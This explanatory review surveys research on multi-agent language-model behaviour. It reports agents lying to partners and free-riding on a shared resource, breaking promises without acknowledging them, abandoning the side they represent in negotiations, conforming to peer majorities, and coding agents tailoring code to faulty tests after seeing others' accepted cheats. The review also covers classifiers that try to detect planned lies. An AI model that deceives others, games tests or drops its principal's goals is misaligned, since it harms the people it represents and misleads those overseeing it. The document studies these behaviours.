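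Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, tested whether communication makes repeated play more cooperative, using Gemma-3-12B, a small open model from Google. Two agents played a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 for 30 rounds, and 10% of their actions were randomly reversed. The agents were told that players sometimes act unintentionally and that each round had a 70% chance of being followed by another. Each agent had one of three personas. Neutral agents had no special instructions. Benevolent agents cared about the other's payoff as much as their own but would defend themselves against exploitation. Deceptive agents were self-interested and "may consider" misleading the other agent. The researchers ran 15 games for every pair of personas, with and without messages.

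In one silent game between neutral agents, one defected in round 6 to see how the other would respond. One agent then returned to cooperation just as the other retaliated. By round 20, each had concluded that the other was unlikely to cooperate again, and both defected until the end. In a game with messages, both agents defected in rounds 16 and 17. One then wrote that it hoped they could "both cooperate moving forward", and both cooperated in round 18.

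Across all the games, neutral agents returned to cooperation after 9% of mutual defections without messages and after 22% with them. If those rates were constant, an agent would keep defecting for about 11 rounds on average without messages and for four or five with them. The improvement is large, but even with messages an agent usually defected again in the next round.

Benevolent agents changed less, intending to cooperate in 28% of rounds without messages and 33% with them. These low rates make their name misleading. Their play most resembled a strict form of tit-for-tat, so the instruction to defend themselves seems to have mattered more than the instruction to care.

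Talking throughout a game helps most when cooperation needs repair. *Playing Against the Machine* reports an experiment in which people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with GPT-5.2. One chat before the first round raised the share of rounds in which people cooperated from 49% to 84%, while a chat before every round raised it only to 85%. The game had no accidental errors, and GPT-5.2 usually opened by cooperating and rarely defected first, so there was little to repair. In an earlier study of human pairs by Fabian Dvorak and Sebastian Fehrler, players saw the other's action wrongly 10% of the time, and chatting before every round increased cooperation more than a single chat did.

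### Lying to a partner that can retaliate

When deceptive agents promised to cooperate, they broke the promise 84% of the time. Neutral agents broke about 1% of their promises, and benevolent agents broke none. Tirapongprasert and colleagues also measured how much a message revealed about the sender's next action, on a scale where 1 bit fully reveals a choice between two equally likely actions. Messages from neutral and benevolent agents revealed about 0.5 bits, and those from deceptive agents revealed 0.02. Deceptive agents wrote much the same promises whether they were cooperating or defecting, as Aumann's objection would predict. The model also fixed its action before writing the message, which is the order that Farrell thought favoured the objection.

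Agents did not gain by lying in this game. The table gives the average payoff per round for the agent named on the left. The researchers don't say which condition it describes, but the numbers fit their results for play with messages.

| | Against neutral | Against deceptive | Against benevolent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Neutral** | 2.33 | 1.55 | 1.84 |
| **Deceptive** | 1.69 | 1.45 | 1.63 |
| **Benevolent** | 2.34 | 1.68 | 1.90 |

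A deceptive agent earned slightly more than its neutral partner, 1.69 to 1.55, but it would have earned 2.33 if it had been neutral too. The partner soon stopped cooperating, and both agents then earned little. With this many accidents, two agents that always tried to cooperate would average 2.89, and two that always tried to defect would average 1.29.

The lies may be hard to detect from the agents' private reasoning or internal activity. A classifier that read the deceptive agents' private reasoning couldn't tell planned lies from promises broken by accident. One that read the model's internal activity separated them perfectly, but the researchers recorded that activity as the model stated its action, so the classifier may have just picked up the word "Cooperate" or "Defect". Only 25 of the 1,261 promises in this test were broken by accident.

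### Which personas would spread

The researchers then asked which persona would take over a large population in which successful types become more common. They used replicator dynamics, a standard model of evolution in games. If xᵢ is the share of type i and A is the payoff table, the share changes at the rate

xᵢ [(Ax)ᵢ − xᵀAx].

The first term in the brackets is the type's average payoff against the current population, and the second is the average payoff of the whole population. In a population with equal shares of all three types, the table gives benevolent agents 1.97, neutral agents 1.91 and deceptive agents 1.59. The overall average is 1.82, so deceptive agents become rarer and the other two types spread.

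A population of one type is stable if a few newcomers of any other type would earn less than the residents. An all-benevolent population is stable because benevolent agents earn 1.90 against each other, while neutral newcomers earn 1.84 and deceptive ones 1.63. The lead over neutral agents is small and based on 15 games per pairing. To see how much luck mattered, Tirapongprasert and colleagues drew games at random from their results 2,000 times and recalculated these earnings each time. With messages, the all-benevolent population was stable in 70% of the draws. Without messages, the neutral population was stable in 86%, the deceptive one in 26% and the benevolent one in 21%. These add up to more than 100% because several populations can be stable at once.

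The evidence that deceptive agents do worst is stronger than the evidence that benevolent agents outperform neutral ones. Deceptive agents earn less than both other types against every opponent in the table. The benevolent agents' advantage could easily disappear with another model or a slightly different persona, and resampling the same games can't show whether it would. That advantage also isn't clearly desirable, since an all-benevolent population earns 1.90 a round, less than the 2.33 of an all-neutral one.

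### Lying to a group that can't exclude the liar

Retaliation is harder when agents share a public good, because everyone benefits from a contribution, including those who contributed nothing. Tirapongprasert and colleagues used a game in which four agents share a supply of apples. In each round, every agent either harvests and splits the apples with the other harvesters, or cleans up waste and gets nothing. Waste grows by 8 units a round and each cleaner removes 4, so two cleaners keep it steady. Once waste passes 15 units, the supply of apples starts to fall, and at 100 units there are none.

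The table shows the average payoff per round in groups with one agent of a different persona.

| Group | Lone agent, silent | Lone agent, with messages | Each of the others, silent | Each of the others, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One deceptive, three benevolent | 3.76 | 7.13 | 2.14 | 1.38 |
| One deceptive, three neutral | 3.92 | 7.87 | 2.03 | 1.21 |
| One neutral, three benevolent | 4.03 | 1.50 | 1.72 | 2.39 |
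| One benevolent, three neutral | 2.03 | 2.17 | 2.45 | 2.07 |

Without messages, a neutral agent among three benevolent ones did about as well as a deceptive agent, so an agent could live off the others' work without lying. When the agents could send messages, the lone neutral agent's payoff fell from 4.03 to 1.50, while the lone deceptive agent's rose from 3.76 to 7.13. Neutral agents never claimed to be cleaning while they harvested, but deceptive agents made that claim in 43% of the rounds in which they harvested.

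The deceptive agent's messages seem to have persuaded the others to clean more often. In groups with one deceptive agent, the others cleaned in 62% to 63% of rounds without messages and in 71% to 78% with them. Three agents cleaning 62% of the time provide 1.9 cleaners a round on average, just short of the two the game needs, while at 75% they provide more than enough. In the group with three benevolent agents, total output rose from 10.2 per round without messages to 11.3 with them, but the deceptive agent's gain was larger than this increase.

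In the prisoner's dilemma, a victim can directly lower the liar's payoff by no longer cooperating, but an agent that stops cleaning lets waste build up for everyone, including the two others still cleaning. The prompt listed what every agent had done in recent rounds, so the group could have noticed the lies, but the agents had no way under the rules to fine the liar or keep it from the apples.

With messages, total output fell slightly even in the two groups without a deceptive agent, because the agents cleaned too much and left apples unpicked. The population model leaves this game out, but including it would probably favour deception. When one benevolent agent joined three deceptive ones and all could send messages, the benevolent agent earned 0.79 a round and each deceptive agent earned 3.32.

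### Larger models

Both main experiments used small models, and the liars in the second were assigned that persona. Larger models without assigned personas also tend to cooperate more when they can talk. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) put five copies of a model in a 20-round public-goods game. Each copy received 20 tokens a round and could put any number of them into a pool. Each token in the pool paid 0.32 to every member. Across six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, agents contributed something 59% of the time when they couldn't communicate and 92% of the time when they could send public messages.

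Private messages alone raised this only to 70%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash contributed less often with them than with no messages at all. Seyedin and colleagues think that private messages encourage side deals, while public ones create norms that the group follows. The results for individual models are unreliable, though. With the same settings and no messages, Gemini contributed 96% of the time in one experiment and 55.5% in another, and each condition had only five runs.

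Qwen Plus remained the least cooperative model. It never contributed in the baseline without messages. With both public and private messages, it contributed 62% of the time and broke a fifth of its promises. Groups of different models that could talk did better when one member could also fine the others. Without such a manager, cooperation fell by 9 to 19.5 percentage points in every mixed group that included Qwen. Fines let a group punish one member without hurting the rest, which was not possible in the apple game.

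*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) found a similar benefit in a game about war. In each round, two copies of a model, such as GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet, chose whether to attack, and the first attack ended the game. When the models couldn't exchange messages, 52 of 80 games ended in war, compared with 34 when they could.

The content of the messages probably didn't cause this drop. Agents submitted each message together with their action, and the other side could read it only in the next round. But 51 of the wars in games without messages and 33 of those in games with messages began in the first round, before anyone had read anything. Knowing that they would be able to talk may have been enough to make the agents more peaceful. It didn't reduce one-sided attacks, which numbered 25 without messages and 27 with them. Nearly all of the improvement came from a fall in simultaneous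 attacks by both sides.

Larger models also break promises without being told to deceive. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) assigned public promises to nine models in single-round games. The models broke them in 56.6% of cases, and most models usually did so without acknowledging it in their reasoning. A follow-up, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), let GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama-4-Maverick write their own announcements over ten rounds, in groups of five. Every condition included announcements, so the follow-up can't show whether talking raised cooperation. Honesty depended on the game, with Claude keeping every promise in one and breaking 62% in another.

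Honesty also developed without cooperation. In one game, five diners split a bill equally. Each earns 3 if all order the cheap meal and 2 if all order the expensive one, but any diner gains by being the only one to order the expensive meal. When GPT-5.2 and Claude played together, both at first announced the cheap meal but usually ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round, they were announcing the expensive meal truthfully. Their trust in each other rose from about 1.3 to 4 on a five-point scale, but their payoff stayed at 2.

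Llama fared much worse in mixed groups because it tended to act on what the others announced. A single Llama agent among four Claude agents earned 0.02 a round, while each Claude agent earned 2.62. Llama's payoff fell to −0.10 when it announced last, after seeing all the other announcements. Shi and colleagues attribute this to Llama treating the announcements as commitments, so seeing more of them gave it more false promises to act on.

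## Do language model agents keep their goals while they talk?

Language model agents often lose part of their goal during a conversation, so a forecast that treats their goals as fixed can be wrong. Two regression agents settle at a compromise because each moves towards its own unchanging target on every turn. A language model agent's goal is usually a few lines of text at the top of a transcript, which also comes to include everything its partner writes. The agent may take on its partner's role, follow the majority or revert to its model's default behaviour. Any of these can lead to an agreement that looks like a compromise.

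### Buyers that start to sell

In *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025), agents traded hotel rooms, cars and industrial supplies. Each agent had its own instructions and scoring rule, and saw only the other's messages. In one conversation, the hotel's agent offered to add late checkout for $20, which brought the room to $160 a night. The customer's agent replied that it had saved the offer, read the terms back and asked, "Is there anything else I can assist you with today". The hotel's agent then booked the room at $160. Under the scoring rule given in the paper, the customer's agent gained 3 points for late checkout and lost 1 for each extra dollar, so the add-on lowered its score by 17 points.

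The researchers call this echoing, which they define as an agent abandoning its assigned identity and taking on its partner's characteristics. They paired 22 versions of the customer's agent with three versions of the seller's, making 66 pairings. They also tried a fourth domain, medical consultation, and collected more than 2,500 conversations in all.

GPT-4o read each conversation in full and judged whether an agent had slipped out of its role and, if so, which agent and in which message. Human reviewers checked 150 of these verdicts and agreed with 91% of them. Other judges were stricter. On a shared sample, GPT-4o flagged 28% of conversations and GPT-4.1 flagged 46%, so the differences between the models tested are more reliable than the exact rates.

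| Model behind the customer's agent | Echoing rate in the three sales domains |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64–73% |
| GPT-4o | 17–58% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5–13% |
| GPT-5 | 2–10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5% on average |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 9.1% on average |

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. Explicit reasoning reduced their echoing only slightly, from 37.7% of conversations to about 33%, whether the reasoning effort was low, medium or high. In the reasoning the researchers examined, the models rarely checked whether a reply suited their role.

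Echoing began at turn 7.6 on average, and conversations with echoing were slightly longer than those without (9.6 turns against 8.7). A longer conversation offers more chances for echoing, so this difference doesn't prove that length causes it. Because echoing tended to start late, some of it came after the agents had settled the terms. In one case, the hotel's agent had already confirmed a room at $140 when the customer's agent repeated the confirmation and said it looked forward to welcoming "Mr. Smith" to the hotel.

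Slipping out of role can even help the buyer. One car dealer's agent asked $35,500 for a car and $500 more for a backup camera. The buyer's agent, now talking like a dealer, offered to include the camera and keep the total at $35,000. The dealer's agent accepted, which saved the buyer $1,000. Echoing therefore shows that an agent has lost its role, which sometimes but not always means a worse deal. Shekkizhar and colleagues report that outcomes varied widely within a single set-up, but they don't separate out how much of that variation was caused by echoing.

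In all three sales domains, the customer's agent slipped into the other's role more often than the seller's agent did. If agents simply copied whoever they talked to, as the word "echoing" suggests, both should switch equally often. The researchers suspect that training is responsible, because it mostly rewards models for serving customers. An agent playing a customer would then be drifting back to its usual job. The medical results are harder to interpret, because most models never echoed there, but Llama 3.1 8B did so in 30% of conversations, well above its average in sales.

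### Attempts to keep agents in role

Shekkizhar and colleagues first tried clearer instructions. The strongest version told the customer's agent that it represented only the customer and was not responsible for the hotel's revenue. This helped some models, but Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed between 64% and 73% with every version of the prompt.

They also tried adding a reminder of the agent's identity to its earlier messages every few turns. The agent mistook the reminder for something it had written and began including it in its replies. In the published example, the agent had already started to speak for the hotel, and the reminder didn't return it to its original role.

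Requiring a fixed reply format worked better, reducing echoing to about 9%. Each reply had to contain one field for the agent's role and another for its message, and only the message went to the partner. However, the test included only GPT and Claude Sonnet models and left out the Gemini models, one of which had the highest echoing rate.

### The pull of another model

Agents can also drift towards each other in subtler ways. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, with one agent supporting a statement and the other opposing it. They converted each reply into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that represents its content, and subtracted the topic's average embedding.

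When two copies of one model debated, their replies ended in a region typical of that model. This also happened when neither copy had a side to defend, so the model seems to shape how a conversation ends.

Different models paired together moved towards each other's regions, but not equally. Claude Haiku moved little and drew its partners towards it, and they picked up its habit of commenting on the discussion itself. GPT-4.1 nano was easily drawn away. Ko and Geiping measure how far a pair comes together by comparing it with copies of the same models talking to themselves:

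contraction = 1 − (distance between the two models' last replies in the debate) / (distance between their last replies in self-play).

If two models end 1 unit apart in self-play and 0.7 apart when they debate each other, the contraction is 0.3. A high contraction could mean that the agents have changed their minds or only that they have started to write alike.

### Following the majority

In larger groups, an agent may change its position just because most of the others disagree with it. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) measured this for nine models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions, from gun control versus gun rights to cats versus dogs. In the main simulations, 50 copies of one model each started with an opinion. One randomly chosen copy at a time saw a list of the other 49 copies' opinions and stated which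 opinion it wanted to support. It read no arguments and had no memory of earlier rounds.

Let m be the share of copies that support opinion A minus the share that support B. For almost all the models and opinions, the probability that the next copy chose A closely followed

P(m) = ½ {tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}.

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. The number β is the strength of the majority's pull, and h is the model's built-in leaning towards A. The table compares a weak leaning towards A (h = 0.1) with a stronger one (h = 0.3) when β is 2.

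| Copies that support A | Their share | Chance that the next copy picks A, h = 0.1 | Chance that the next copy picks A, h = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 50 | 20% | 12% | 23% |
| 15 of 50 | 30% | 23% | 40% |
| 25 of 50 | 50% | 60% | 77% |
| 40 of 50 | 80% | 94% | 97% |

Support for A tends to grow when the chance of picking A is higher than A's current share, and to shrink when it is lower. With the weak leaning, a group that starts evenly split moves towards A and settles with about 49 supporters. A group that starts with only 10 supporters settles with about two, although every copy leans towards A. The turning point is at about 20 supporters. With the stronger leaning, the group ends up favouring A wherever it starts.

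The group can get stuck on the side it leans against only if β is greater than 1 and the size of h is below

√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β),

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. For β = 2 this limit is about 0.27, which is why the two columns behave differently. De Marzo and colleagues found that more than 60% of opinion pairs fell below the limit for Gemma 3 27B, and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. They then started groups with 95% of copies on the disfavoured side, and the formula separated the groups that stayed there from those that recovered.

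In one test, 35 stubborn agents changed the opinion of a group of 50, and the group kept its new opinion after the researchers removed the stubborn agents. In each of three model families, the larger model tended to follow the majority more closely, though the difference was pronounced in only one family.

These copies knew only how many agents held each view, and they didn't represent anyone. An agent with firm instructions from a user might keep its position for longer. The result is most relevant to questions that the user's instructions leave open, where the agent has only its model's leaning as a reason to resist the majority.

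### The number of agents

Group size alone can change which side wins. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) studies a naming game in which two agents at a time meet and each picks one of two words. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't, and each agent remembers its last five meetings. To simulate very large groups, the researchers recorded how likely a model was to pick each word after every possible memory, then drew choices from those probabilities.

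In groups of 24, interaction often strengthened a preference that single agents already had. It could also create a strong preference where single agents had none, or reverse an existing one. A single Llama 3.1 agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay".

Larger groups were more predictable. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", they settled on "African" in 60% of runs with three agents, 72% with ten, 98% with 100 and practically all with 1,000. The group size at which the winning word became certain ranged from two agents to around 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A company that tests its agents in pairs could therefore get different results when it deploys hundreds.

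Flint and colleagues call a mismatch between individual agents' preferences and the group's choice "collective misalignment", and stress that this is different from conflict with human values. The mismatch doesn't necessarily mean that the agents lost their goals. They were told to maximise their points and earned points only by matching, so an agent that gave up its preferred word was following its instructions. De Marzo and colleagues' agents earned nothing by agreeing, which makes their conformity harder to justify.

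### Cheating that spreads

Agents can also drop a rule they were given after seeing another agent break it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 coding agents. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. Its instructions were to report a task it couldn't complete and not to tailor code to the tests.

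Most of the experiments used gpt-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of each member's work, 94% of agents cheated if they saw a cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

One of two explanations Vaid considers is that the label "accepted" works as permission. In support of this, agents that hadn't seen a cheat still cheated in 30 of 68 cases after reading that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 for agents that hadn't read this. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%.

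The other explanation is that agents learn how to cheat from the record. This would explain why so many copied rejected cheats. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. Both explanations probably apply, so catching a cheat isn't enough to stop other agents from copying it if they can still read it.

Much of the effect seems to depend on the agent's context. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. Starting again with a clean transcript may remove most of the influence.

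In networks of 256 agents, where each saw the work of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Warnings from honest agents helped if they came early. After a warning about an unlabelled cheat, 20% of agents cheated, but 82% did so if the cheat had already been accepted into the record.

Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so knowing which company made a model doesn't reliably predict how it will behave. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems, and the agents in a team had no conflicting goals. It is not known whether a negotiating agent would break a rule such as "never reveal the budget" after seeing others do so.

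### Telling a compromise from a lost goal

When two agents stop disagreeing, they may have reached a real compromise, or one may have stopped playing its role or gone along with the other, or they may have started repeating themselves.

Text can stop changing without any agreement between agents. In *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (2025), a single small model repeatedly rewrote its own output, and with some prompts the text settled within 20 to 30 steps. Ko and Geiping cite an Anthropic report that more than 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols with very few words.

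*CORE* (Pandey, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a score that can detect when a conversation is stuck. It multiplies three quantities, so it is low if a conversation has few distinct themes, repeats its phrases or changes little in meaning from one message to the next. Across pairs drawn from eight small models, the score averaged 0.25 for casual talk, 0.16 for cooperation and 0.15 for competition. Competitive conversations scored about as low as cooperative ones, so the score can't show whether the agents agree.

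A more direct test is to change one agent's private instructions and run the exchange again. If two regression agents have equal influence over a single number, raising one agent's target by 10 raises the compromise by 5. A tester could likewise lower a hotel customer's limit from $150 to $130 and see whether the average price over many runs falls. If it doesn't, the customer's goal isn't affecting the result.

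The agent could still have kept its goal but been unable to achieve it, for example because its partner overwrote the shared answer on every turn. To check, the tester could offer the agent a better deal late in the conversation, which it will take if it still has its goal.

Testing for conformity requires a different comparison, because an agent may be right to follow others who know more. In *When Identity Skews Debate* (2026), researchers removed the labels that showed an agent which answers were its own and which came from a peer. If an agent's choice changes when the labels disappear, it was responding to the source as well as the content. Agents deferred to peers far more often than they favoured their own answers. Running the agent alone is another useful check. Bertalanič and Fortuna, in *The Cost of Consensus*, found that copies of one model that debated hard problems often did worse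 than a single copy working by itself.

| Cause of the apparent agreement | Evidence for it | Consequence for the person represented |
|---|---|---|
| Real compromise | The result moves with both people's instructions, and each agent would still accept better terms | The person gets less than they asked for, but their wishes counted |
| Loss of role | The agent speaks or decides for the other side, and its own instructions stop affecting the result | The person may be bound by a concession that won them nothing |
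| Conformity | The agent's position changes with the number or identity of its peers, without new arguments | The person gets the group's view presented as their agent's own judgement |
| Repetitive text | Messages barely change, and the agents have not accepted any specific terms | The person has no deal and may still pay for the conversation |

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports that deployed agents with access to email and chat fell into conversational loops that used up resources. They also turned short tasks into background processes with no stopping condition.

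It is harder to notice when agents lose their roles because they usually still complete the task. In Shekkizhar and colleagues' experiments, 93% of conversations ended in a completed transaction, and the researchers looked for echoing only among these. A company that tracked completed bookings would have counted the $160 room as a success. It would have had to compare the final terms with the customer's private instructions to find the problem.
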